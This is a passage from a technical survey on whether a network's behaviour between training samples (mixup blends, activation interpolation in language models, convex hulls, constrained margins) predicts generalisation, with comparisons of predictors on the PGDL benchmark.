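If the rest of the model were linear, the result would be a straight line from 0 to 1. Janiak and colleagues first tried pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. In one pair, a house "was very" or "was in", and the small model Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" and "a" as the next words. For this pair and two others like it, the output hardly changed except for a jump around the middle. Pairs with similar endings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", gave nearly straight lines.

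Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of activations divides into stable regions, within which the output barely changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The flat stretches support this conclusion well. The straight lines for similar prompts are harder to interpret, because dividing by the final distance hides how small the total change may have been. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models. They suspect that more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

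To check that the pattern was general, they ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books through Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, starting from an almost straight line in models with random weights. This steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. When they replaced the vector after the seventh layer instead of the first, the jump was gentler but still clear. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

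The regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a piecewise linear network. On the path from one prompt to another, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switched on or off, while the output typically jumped only once. Many linear pieces can therefore make up one long stretch where the output is flat.

This behaviour is far from the steady change along the whole path that mixup trains for. Yet a model that keeps prompt A's answer until the halfway point and then switches to B's would get a perfect score on a test that accepts only the answer with the larger share, though it would do badly on a test of linearity. The language models become less linear as they grow and as they learn, which is a reason not to treat linearity as a sign of quality in every kind of network. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, the 2026 study that blended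 two components inside trained models, found the same tendency towards jumps, which grew with depth and scale. Size and training improve a model in many ways at once, and neither study measured whether models of the same size with sharper jumps do better on new text.

### Why the flat regions might exist

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a possible reason for the flat regions. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. The features then overlap, and each one adds a little noise to the others. A model would need to remove that noise, and it could do so by ignoring small changes unless they point along a real feature.

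If so, a push along a single feature should change the output sooner than an equally large push spread over two features. To find directions that are likely to be features, they took at least 30 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged the differences between the activations. They then rotated an ordinary activation towards such a direction and recorded the angle at which the output near the end of the model left its flat stretch. The rotation kept the activation's length constant, whereas plain averaging of two equally long vectors gives a shorter one unless they point the same way.

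For two directions, the points at which the flat stretch ends satisfy approximately

$$\left(\frac{u_1}{r_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{u_2}{r_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

Here u₁ and u₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions, and r₁ and r₂ are how large a push along each direction alone must be to end the flat stretch. The exponent p is 2 if only the overall size of the push matters, and larger if the model is especially sensitive to the individual directions.

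For the directions "wealth" and "gender" in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted value was 2.40. Across six models, directions built from sentence pairs gave about 2.3. Directions from two automatic methods for finding features gave lower values, though still above 2. Random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary activations both gave about 2.

The effect is consistent but small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along one of them to have the same effect. For p = 2.4, that is only 6% larger. This fits error correction but doesn't show that the flat regions exist because of noise removal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did much of their work in Gemma-2-9B, so the experiments also extend the 2024 findings to Gemma. They chose their layers based on a 2025 result by Shinkle and Heimersheim that the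 flat stretches become more pronounced the further downstream one measures.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives a related picture without interpolating. It fits a statistical model made of many local clusters to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some clusters are narrow and contain activations for a few specific tokens, while others cover a broad theme. Narrow clusters are more common in Gemma and broad ones in Llama. The clusters show where activations tend to lie, and these regions need not match the regions where the output is constant. But if activations come in clusters, the average of two of them may well fall in a gap where activations rarely or never occur in normal use.

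### Half a word

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of in-between input, one of which is the average of two tokens' input vectors. The paper reports that pretrained models treat this average as having a different meaning from either token. In the classifier tests, this would be called a miss. The distance curves of Janiak and colleagues can't detect a miss, because they show only how far the output has moved from prompt A's output, not whether it passed through a third answer on the way. Marro and colleagues also intervene before the first layer, while Janiak and colleagues intervene after it.

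The other kind of in-between input is a token that counts for less than one token. A transformer's attention mechanism builds each new vector as a weighted sum of information from the earlier tokens. Marro and colleagues multiply each token's contribution by a "duration", which is 1 for an ordinary token, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They gave Llama 3 8B a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentions. With normal durations, the model answered 4. As they reduced the duration of the four "apple" tokens, the most probable answer fell from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1, and the probabilities changed smoothly.

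They repeated this with 200 counting questions and found on average 190% more distinct answers than a model that always gave the same count would produce. The model was never trained on half-tokens, so its sensible behaviour there must come from what it learned on whole ones. Durations are an unusually clean test of behaviour between training inputs because the expected answer is fairly clear. But the experiment covers a simple kind of question, and for most sentences the right answer is much less obvious when a word counts only half.

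### Why whole sequences are hard to mix

None of these language-model experiments mixes two whole texts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, a paper on protecting private data during fine-tuning, explain why this is awkward. Tokens are discrete, so one can't average them like pixels. A program can take some tokens from each text, or encode each text as a vector and average the vectors. The second approach works for classification, because each text then has one vector and one label, and the classifier makes a single prediction.

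When a model generates text, every prediction depends on everything before it. If a program mixes "The capital of France is" with "My sister plays the" in proportions 0.7 and 0.3, the next word can still have a mixed label, such as 70% "Paris" and 30% "violin". But whichever word comes next fits only one of the texts, and the hidden vectors at later positions would combine two unrelated contexts, which Chen and colleagues describe as semantic contamination. Texts also differ in length and word order, so the fifth vector of one may belong to a verb and the fifth of the other to a comma. Chen and colleagues note that, for these reasons, mixup for text has mostly been used for classification.

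Janiak and colleagues avoid the problem by changing a single vector at the last token and looking at one prediction. For the prompts that differ only in their last word, this is a true path from one prompt to the other. For the 1,000 unrelated pairs, it isn't quite, because the earlier tokens still belong to prompt A, so even at s = 1 the model combines prompt B's last vector with prompt A's context.

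## Why would behaviour between training samples say anything about new data?

On the PGDL benchmark, networks that misclassify more blends of their training images also tend to have lower test accuracy. The reason isn't obvious, since users send a classifier ordinary photographs, not blends. One possible explanation is that new images lie between old ones, so testing between training samples covers the region where new data fall. Alternatively, blends may expose labels the network has memorised, or mixing may change an image in the ways that real images differ from one another.

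### Do new images lie between old ones?

A convex combination of some points is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) defines the convex hull of the points as the set of all their convex combinations. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. Every mixup blend lies in the hull of the training set by definition. If most new images lay there too, we could reasonably expect accuracy on blends to be linked to accuracy on new images.

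Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new images almost never lie there. They start from a 1988 theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier ones if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost surely falls outside if N is smaller. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be enough for about 42 dimensions. At 100 dimensions the formula requires about 11 trillion samples, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.

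Images don't fill a ball evenly, and many researchers believe they lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels. Balestriero and colleagues found that this doesn't help by itself. They sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through d dimensions, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with d. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data.

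They then took the 512-unit representation that a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, gives to each image, kept a few randomly chosen units, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Units kept | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

With all 512 units the shares can only be lower, because weights that reproduce a whole representation also reproduce any part of it.

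*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of its training set in the full pixel space. The same was true in a 64-unit layer near the end of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The distances are moderate, since the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images are 4,838 units apart on average.

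Pairwise blends cover only a tiny part of the hull. For one test image, Yousefzadeh found that the nearest point of the hull was a weighted average of 26 training images, whereas a mixup blend uses two. The CIFAR-10 training images have about 1.25 billion line segments between them, but together these fill none of the volume of the 3,072-dimensional space. An even blend of two independently chosen images also has half the variance of a single image, so it typically lies only about 71% as far from the average image.

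### The reply from the last hidden layer

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this geometry but thinks the hull is taken in the wrong space. Suppose a network's representation of a digit moves along a quarter circle as the digit turns from 0 to 90 degrees. The representation at 45 degrees is between those at 0 and 90 degrees in angle, but it lies well off the straight segment that joins them.

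To find a space more like the angle, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the last hidden layer, which always had 128 units. Bonnasse-Gahot then trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and reconstructs it, on that layer's activations. The reconstructions were fed to the rest of the frozen classifier. A middle layer of four or eight units was enough to keep the original accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer units. The great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images in these small spaces, but not in the 128 dimensions of the hidden layer.

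The high share of new points inside the hull is not very surprising. With tens of thousands of training points in eight dimensions, few new points from the same source could fall outside, and Balestriero and colleagues had already found more than 90% inside when they used ten units chosen at random. It is more informative that so few dimensions preserve the classifier's accuracy.

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being in the hull matters. With 16 units in the middle layer, about half of the test images lay inside the hull, which allowed a comparison with those outside. Distance to the nearest training sample predicted whether the network would be right, and hull membership added little reliable information. A group of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, did not follow this pattern for some measures of distance.

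*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right. Most predictions are close to interpolation on the curved surface where the data lie, but count as extrapolation by the hull definition. Neither account justifies using blends in place of new images. In pixel space, the test images are outside the hull and the blends are inside it. In Bonnasse-Gahot's small space, a straight path generally corresponds to a curve in the hidden layer, but the tests on the PGDL benchmark mix along straight lines in the pixels or the first layer.

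Balestriero and colleagues go further and say that a model's behaviour inside the hull barely affects its performance on new data. That is hard to accept as a claim about prediction, because blends lie in the hull and the benchmark results show that accuracy on them helps to rank networks. One likely reason is that the same weights compute the network's output inside and outside the hull, so a network that is erratic inside may well be erratic just outside.

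### What blends might reveal about memorised labels

Natekar and Sharma also suggest that accuracy on blends could indicate how many random labels a network has trained on. Suppose a dog photograph in the training set is wrongly labelled "cat". A network with 100% training accuracy has to answer "cat" for this photograph, but if it has otherwise learned what dogs look like, it may do so only in a small region around the photograph. The same-class test blends the photograph with a genuine cat and expects "cat". The blend lies outside that region and is half dog, so the network may well answer "dog", which counts as an error.

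The test would be quite sensitive to such labels, because one bad sample is enough to spoil a pair. If a share q of the labels in each class is wrong, the share of same-class pairs with at least one wrong label is

$$1-(1-q)^2$$

which is 19% when 10% of the labels are wrong, and 36% when 20% are.

Mouton measured the margins of training images, including mislabelled ones, where the margin is the distance from an image to the nearest point at which the network's predicted class changes. The experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% changed, in many widths. An optimiser searched for the nearest such point for 10,000 training images per network. Mislabelled images had smaller margins on average than correctly labelled ones in the same network. They also affected neighbouring images, and correctly labelled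 images had much smaller margins than in networks trained on clean labels. Crowding explains only part of this, since the distance to the nearest image with a different label accounted for 17% of the variation in margins in the largest MNIST network and 11% in the largest CIFAR-10 network.

However, a small region isn't always a bad sign. Mouton also replaced some training images with random noise and kept their labels. These noise images had small margins too, but on MNIST they hardly affected accuracy on held-out images, probably because the noise is so far from any real digit.

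### What a network still encodes after memorising

The argument about the mislabelled dog assumes that a network can memorise the wrong label and still, in some sense, represent the photograph as a dog. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found good evidence for this. They trained networks on data in which a set share of the labels had been redrawn at random, then built a simple classifier from each layer's representations. For each class, the classifier finds the flat subspace that captures 99% of the variance of the training representations with that label, and it assigns a test image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's representation. Like the network, this classifier is fitted using only the corrupted labels.

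With 80% of the labels redrawn, about 72% are wrong, because some redrawn labels happen to be right. A fully connected network trained on MNIST with these labels classified 34% of test images correctly, while the classifier built on its later layers classified more than 80% correctly. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 25% and about 75%. In every case with partly corrupted labels except a ResNet-18 with 20% of the labels redrawn, the classifier was more accurate than the network when built on at least one of its layers. With 40% redrawn on MNIST, the classifier also recovered the true labels of more than 90% of the training images, although about 36% of the labels it was given were wrong.

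Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, followed the same kind of network through training. The hidden ability peaked early, at about the same time as the network's test accuracy. That accuracy then fell considerably as the network memorised the wrong labels, while the best layers usually lost less. They also built a linear version of the classifier and wrote it into the weights of the network's last layer. This often raised test accuracy without further training, so a large part of the loss came from how the last layer used the representations.

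Some of this ability doesn't come from training. The classifier did significantly better than chance even on the representations of a network with random weights, since images of one class already resemble each other. Ketha and Ramaswamy's results make it plausible that a trained network still represents a mislabelled dog partly as a dog. But because they didn't test blends, their results don't show what the network predicts for an image halfway between that dog and a cat.

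One earlier result suggests the opposite. When Salman and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 images with random labels, the networks gave every point between two same-label images their shared label. Because all the labels were random, the blends had no true pattern to follow, and 1,000 images leave much of the input space empty. The outcome could be different with a few wrong labels among many correct ones. This would be simple to test, and Diaz-Rodriguez proposes a similar experiment that involves training on corrupted labels and examining the paths between samples.

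Even if the argument is right, it can explain little of the success on the PGDL benchmark. All the networks in a task were trained on the same dataset, with the same wrong labels, and nearly all of them fitted those labels. They may have memorised the labels in different ways, but the number of wrong labels can't distinguish the networks.

### Directions in which images vary

The remaining explanation concerns the direction of the disturbance. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) studied it in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, using margins instead of blends. On most tasks in the PGDL benchmark, they found only a weak relation between the size of ordinary pixel-space margins around a network's training images and its performance on new images.

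One argument is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images don't vary. The border pixels of an MNIST digit are black in every training image. A network may change its answer when someone brightens them slightly, but no real digit will have bright borders, so this weakness does no harm on test images. A useful margin should ignore such directions.

Their method, which they call constrained margins, works as follows:

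1. Compute the principal components of the training images. These are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them.
2. Keep the first few. An automatic rule looks for the bend in the curve of variance per component, and it chose between three and eight.
3. From each of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, search for the nearest class boundary, moving only along these directions.
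4. Average the distances. A larger average predicts higher test accuracy.

If z_a and z_b are the logits of the predicted class and a rival class, and p_1 to p_m are the chosen components, one step of the search estimates the distance as

$$d(x) = \frac{z_a - z_b}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(p_k\cdot(\nabla z_a-\nabla z_b)\big)^2}}$$

The ordinary margin instead divides by the full length of the gradient difference. The search repeats this step, moving a little each time and keeping pixel values in their valid range, until the distance settles.

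Suppose two networks, P and Q, both have a lead of 6 for the correct class. In P, the lead changes by 3 per unit along a useful direction, in which images vary a lot, and by 40 along a direction of faint noise. In Q, the rates are 6 and 10. The ordinary margins are 0.15 for P and 0.51 for Q, so Q looks better. Along the useful direction alone, the margins are 2 for P and 1 for Q, so the ranking reverses.

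Mouton and colleagues compared both kinds of margin with test accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation:

| Task | Components kept | Ordinary margins | Constrained margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2: SVHN | 3 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 4: CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 5: CINIC-10 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 6: Oxford Flowers | 8 | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| 7: Oxford Pets | 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
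| 8: Fashion-MNIST | 4 | −0.12 | 0.60 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, flips and crops | 5 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.66 |

If there are no ties, an average of 0.24 means ranking about 62% of pairs of networks correctly, and 0.66 means 83%. Most of the improvement comes from four tasks: the two on CIFAR-10 and those on Oxford Flowers and Fashion-MNIST. The researchers developed the method on Tasks 1 to 5 only. Its average on the four hidden tasks was 0.68, slightly higher than on the others, so the result doesn't look like a product of tuning.

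Both the choice of directions and their small number matter. When Mouton replaced the first ten components with ten random ones, the correlation was much lower on the two tasks tested (1 and 6). Adding more components gradually lowered the correlation to that of ordinary margins.

Mouton also measured which directions the ordinary search moves in, using three networks from each of four tasks. The components that hold the first 70% of the variance in the images accounted for roughly 1% or less of the movement to the nearest boundary, while those that hold only the last 1% of the variance accounted for 40% to 80%. Boundary points found by the ordinary search look identical to the original image, while those found by the constrained search may black out part of a photograph or make a pair of trousers look faintly like a shoe.

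### From margins to blends

Mixing resembles the constrained search because it moves an image towards another real image. For two independently chosen images, the average squared movement along component k is

$$E\big[(p_k\cdot(x_2-x_1))^2\big] = 2v_k$$

at full length, where v_k is the variance of the images along that component. Components that hold 70% of the variance therefore receive 70% of the squared movement, and the faint directions that hold 1% receive only 1%. For same-class pairs, the variance within the class takes the place of the total. Random noise, by contrast, spreads its movement evenly. On CIFAR-10, the first five components would receive about 0.16% of it, which fits the finding of Schiff and colleagues that mixing in a second image predicted the generalisation gap better than adding noise did.

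The evidence favours this explanation over the other two. Restricting the direction of the search, with the same networks and images, turned a poor predictor into a good one. The explanation also works when every network has the same wrong labels, and it doesn't require new images to lie in the hull. But the link to mixing is indirect. A more direct test would keep only the part of each blend's movement along the first few components and check whether accuracy on blends still predicts the gap.

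The explanation also doesn't cover some cases well. On CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, constrained margins did worse than ordinary ones, and a faster version of the method reached its best correlation there, 0.40, with 270 components instead of five. On Task 1, the relation between margin and test accuracy differed between networks with two and with six convolutional layers, so the same margin could correspond to different accuracies at different depths.

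High variance can also be misleading in principle. Mouton describes two classes that differ slightly in one feature, while all the other features vary widely within each class. The first principal component then runs along the class boundary, and the constrained margin is very large however well the classes are separated. Mixing would work better in this case, because a line between samples from different classes has to cross the boundary.

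### Correlation across networks and cause

None of this shows that smooth behaviour between samples causes good performance on new data. Good training settings could improve both separately. The CMI score only partly controls for this, because it holds two settings fixed at a time.

Experiments that change this behaviour directly have had mixed results. Mouton and colleagues cite Elsayed and colleagues, who trained networks with a loss that enlarges margins. The margins grew, but test accuracy did not improve significantly. They also cite studies in which training on adversarial examples, which enlarges margins in pixel space, lowered test accuracy. Those margins were not restricted to the directions in which images vary, so these results leave open whether enlarging constrained margins would improve test accuracy. In a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained on same-class blends,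 the kind Natekar and Sharma used in their test, and saw no gain in test accuracy.

The distillation experiments of Medina and colleagues are more favourable. Training small networks on blends made them more linear between samples. Ranking the larger networks they copied by the size of this change gave the same order as ranking them by the small networks' average gain in accuracy on distorted CIFAR-100 images. With only four larger networks, two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24. The gains were largest for smooth distortions, and at high severity, distortions that destroy fine detail left all the small networks trained on blends below the baseline. Blending also gives the small network many more inputs on which to copy the larger one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from those inputs or from the increased linearity.

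## How does the test compare with other predictors, and where does it fail?

Researchers have computed several other measures on the same 550 PGDL networks, so these measures can be compared with accuracy on blends task by task. Constrained margins, the distances to the class boundary along the few directions in which images vary most, ranked the networks well without any mixing.

### Five measures on the same networks

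Fragmentation measures the number of class regions on a plane through three training images, but not their size. Mouton and colleagues therefore added foreign-class coverage, the share of the plane that the network assigns to a class other than that of the three images. Suppose a tester checks 2,500 points on a plane through three cat photographs. One network classifies five separate patches of ten points each as "dog" and the rest as "cat", which gives a fragmentation of 6 and a coverage of 2%. Another classifies a single block of 1,000 points as "dog" and the rest as "cat", which gives a fragmentation of 2 and a coverage of 40%. The second network ranks as better by fragmentation but worse by coverage.

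These are the CMI scores for both measures, constrained margins and the two leading mixup measures:

| Task | Winning entry (equal mixing × clustering index) | Gi-score with equal mixing | Constrained margins | Fragmentation | Foreign-class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.00 | 0.04 | 39.49 | 3.25 | 0.08 |
| 2: SVHN | 32.05 | 38.08 | 51.98 | 13.09 | 27.64 |
| 4: CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 31.79 | 33.76 | 21.44 | 15.92 | 29.49 |
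| 5: CINIC-10 | 15.92 | 20.33 | 4.93 | 31.23 | 22.61 |
| 6: Oxford Flowers (hidden) | 43.99 | 40.06 | 30.83 | 37.14 | 40.10 |
| 7: Oxford Pets (hidden) | 12.59 | 13.19 | 13.26 | 2.53 | 16.45 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST (hidden) | 9.24 | 10.30 | 13.48 | 10.91 | 9.99 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, flips and crops (hidden) | 25.86 | 33.16 | 51.46 | 17.46 | 37.24 |
| Average of Tasks 1–5 | 19.94 | 23.05 | 29.46 | 15.87 | 19.96 |
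| Average of hidden tasks | 22.92 | 24.18 | 27.26 | 17.01 | 25.94 |

Each of the five measures scores highest on at least one task, and constrained margins score highest on four. Their lead on the hidden tasks is small. By the rough conversion used earlier, their score of 27.26 corresponds to ranking about 80% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with about 77% for the winning entry's 22.92. The lead also depends on one task, CIFAR-10 with flips and crops. On the other three hidden tasks, constrained margins average 19.2, behind foreign-class coverage (22.2), the winning entry (21.9) and the combined Gi-score (21.2).

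The measures differ most on the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks, where constrained margins ranked about 85% of pairs correctly and the two mixup measures were practically uninformative. Mixing can work on these networks, since an average of two Pal-scores did well, but that variant did poorly elsewhere. On CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, the order reverses: the winning entry scored 15.92 and constrained margins scored 4.93. Those networks range from 25% to 67% in test accuracy, so they shouldn't be hard to tell apart. Mouton and colleagues looked for a training setting that could account for the low score and found no single cause.

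Across the eight tasks, the scores for foreign-class coverage and the combined Gi-score have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.38 for the combined Gi-score and constrained margins. The higher correlation makes sense because foreign-class coverage is itself a kind of mixing test. It samples points from a rectangle containing three images of the same class. The triangle between the images usually fills half of the rectangle, and every point in it is a blend of the three. Points in the other half give at least one image a negative weight, so they are not blends. Constrained margins seem to measure something different, which makes them more promising to combine with a mixup score.

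The measures also differ in the access and computation they need. Mixing at the input uses only the training images, their labels and the network's predicted classes, so a tester could run it without seeing the network's weights. Foreign-class coverage needs no further access, but it takes 1.25 million predictions per network (500 planes of 2,500 points each), compared with about 4,500 for the winners' mixing test on CIFAR-10. Constrained margins need gradients and take one to two minutes per network on a data-centre graphics processor.

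### A generated test set

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used generated images instead of blends. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator that produces images with a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. They trained a GAN on the same training set as the classifiers, used it to generate labelled images, and measured each classifier's accuracy on them. For the PGDL benchmark, they predicted the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on the generated images.

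The next table compares this with the combined Gi-score and with the competition's runner-up, which measured how well networks handle altered training images, such as flipped, cropped or recoloured ones.

| Task | Generated images | Altered images (runner-up) | Gi-score with equal mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 62.62 | 52.59 | 0.04 |
| 2: SVHN | 34.72 | 20.62 | 38.08 |
| 4: CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 52.80 | 57.81 | 33.76 |
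| 5: CINIC-10 | 53.56 | 24.89 | 20.33 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST | 30.25 | 13.79 | 10.30 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, flips and crops | 33.51 | 11.30 | 33.16 |
| Average of the six | 44.58 | 30.17 | 22.61 |

Generated images did better than mixing on five of the six tasks, although the difference on the last task is negligible. Constrained margins average 30.46 on the same six tasks.

The GAN method also estimates the accuracy itself, whereas a mixing test only ranks networks. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers of many designs, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, and used each one's accuracy on generated images as its predicted test accuracy. R², the coefficient of determination, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It was 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on TinyImageNet. On DEMOGEN, the older collection of 756 networks, a fitted straight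 line raised R² to between 0.98 and 0.995, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for the best earlier method, which used margins.

These results are surprising because GANs often reproduce only part of the variety in their training data. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues found a partial explanation in ResNets that had fitted their training images almost perfectly. In the networks' hidden representations, the generated images lay closer to the test images than the training images did. A classifier has adapted to its training images, but generated images are new to it, as are blends, although blends don't look like photographs.

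The GAN-based predictor needs a good generator for every dataset. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues left out Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets because GAN training needed a lot of adjustment to work on them, which they attributed to small training sets and very uneven class sizes. Mixing has no generator to train, and equal mixing had its best score on Oxford Flowers. The default GAN settings were also designed around CIFAR-10, which may have helped the GAN-based predictor on tasks with similar images.

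Mouton doubts that the GAN method counts as a complexity measure, because it doesn't link any property of the network to its generalisation. The objection partly applies to mixing too, since both methods count mistakes on artificial images. This objection matters much more to someone who wants to understand generalisation than to someone who only wants to pick the best network.

Two published comparisons contain errors that affect the mixup scores. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues list 25.22 and 22.19 for the winning entry on the first two tasks, but those scores belong to the clustering index alone. In their paper on constrained margins, Mouton and colleagues give 23.62 as the combined Gi-score's average on the hidden tasks, but that is its average over all eight tasks.

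### Which neurons respond alike

Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, used no artificial images at all. They studied which neurons in a network respond alike to real ones:

1. Run 2,000 training images through the network and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Sample 3,000 neurons, favouring those that are often the most active in the network.
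3. Define the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the absolute correlation of their responses. Neurons with a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 are 0.1 apart.
4. Raise a threshold from 0 to 1, linking all neurons whose distance is below it. Record when groups of neurons merge, and when loops of linked neurons appear and fill in.
5. Summarise these thresholds, for example by their averages and standard deviations, and fit a linear regression that predicts the generalisation gap from them.

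They repeated the sampling of neurons 20 times per network. The regression needs a set of similar networks with known gaps, which a mixing test doesn't. They fitted it on half of the networks in a task and tested it on the other half, and did the same with single measures from the three best teams in the competition:

| Measure | R² on CIFAR-10, VGG-like | R² on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Topological summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
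| Winning team | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Runner-up (altered images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Third team | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The topological figures are probably somewhat flattering, because they are for the best of 33 combinations of summaries, and a different combination won on each task. R² can't be compared with CMI scores. But the winning entry's CMI score of 0.00 doesn't rule out a relation across the 96 networks as a whole, and the regression on the same task, with an R² of −0.05, showed no linear relation there either. However, Ballester and colleagues describe the winning measure only by its clustering index, so it isn't certain that their version included the mixing.

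The summaries also separated the networks by depth, with those of six, nine and twelve convolutional layers forming distinct clusters on SVHN. Depth strongly influences the gap in this task, so some of the 0.93 may reflect depth, which is already known from a network's architecture.

### When pooling reverses the trend

Pooling networks of different depths can do worse than flatter a measure. It can reverse the trend, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox: a relation that holds inside every subgroup disappears or turns around when the subgroups are combined. In this invented example, networks with fewer errors on blends have smaller gaps at each depth:

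| Network | Convolutional layers | Error on blends | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10% | 16 |
| B | 6 | 14% | 18 |
| C | 6 | 18% | 20 |
| D | 12 | 22% | 6 |
| E | 12 | 26% | 8 |
| F | 12 | 30% | 10 |

The error on blends correctly ranks all six pairs of networks with equal depth. It ranks all nine pairs of unequal depth wrongly, because the deep networks make more errors on blends but generalise better. Its accuracy over all 15 pairs is 40%. Someone who plotted the six networks together would conclude that networks with more errors on blends generalise better.

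Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a Simpson's paradox in the SVHN task when they studied measures computed from a network's weights alone. One measure was the logarithm of the spectral norm, averaged over layers. The spectral norm is the most a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Learning theory suggests that networks with smaller norms should generalise better, and this held when all the SVHN networks were pooled. Among networks of equal depth, however, those with larger norms generally had higher test accuracy. The pooled data seemed to confirm the theory only because they mixed depths. The trend for a second measure, which describes the shape of the distribution of each matrix's eigenvalues, also reversed in this task, but the trend for the product of the two measures did not.

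They didn't examine mixing, and they used ordinary correlations because they thought a single aggregate score would have hidden the effect. The CMI score compares networks that share settings, but it can also mislead because it keeps only the lowest result. In the example, the groups that share a depth would score 100. If some other choice of settings put all six networks in one group, that group would score 2.9, and the measure's final score would be 2.9 even though it works perfectly at any fixed depth.

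This might have happened to the mixup measures on the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks, which have either one or three convolutional blocks. Fragmentation at the input ranked those networks slightly worse than chance, which is consistent with a reversal, but the tables above don't separate scores by depth, so they can't show whether one occurred. Constrained margins have a milder version of the problem. On five of the eight tasks, Mouton and colleagues found that networks of different depths followed separate trends between margin and test accuracy. Comparing only networks of the same depth avoids the reversal, but it doesn't help a developer choose the depth, which is one of the choices developers most want help with.

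### Small networks that fit their data

The PGDL networks take images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, including Oxford photographs of flowers and pets reduced to that size. Mouton used only networks with 2 to 12 layers and left out ResNets because of the computation required.

The networks also all reach at least 99% training accuracy, and the test may depend on that. Suppose two networks both have 80% test accuracy, but one has 100% training accuracy and the other has 85%, so their gaps are 20 and 5 points. The second network already misclassifies some training images and will probably misclassify many blends of them, so a mixing test could easily predict that it has the larger gap. Differences in training accuracy matter even within the benchmark. In several of the depth groups that Martin and Mahoney examined, the networks that fitted their training images most completely had the lowest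 test accuracy. In one SVHN group, training accuracy accounted for 83% of the variation in test accuracy.

The evidence for larger models is limited and indirect. Medina and colleagues compared only four large classifiers. Newer designs did better in Swaminathan and Akgün's tests, but either the design or the training recipe could explain the advantage. Comparing a transformer with a convolutional network may therefore measure something other than generalisation.

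Schiff and colleagues list language models and time series as future work. Testing language models would require a new definition of the right answer, because two passages don't share a single class when the model's task is to write text.

### Networks that trained on blends

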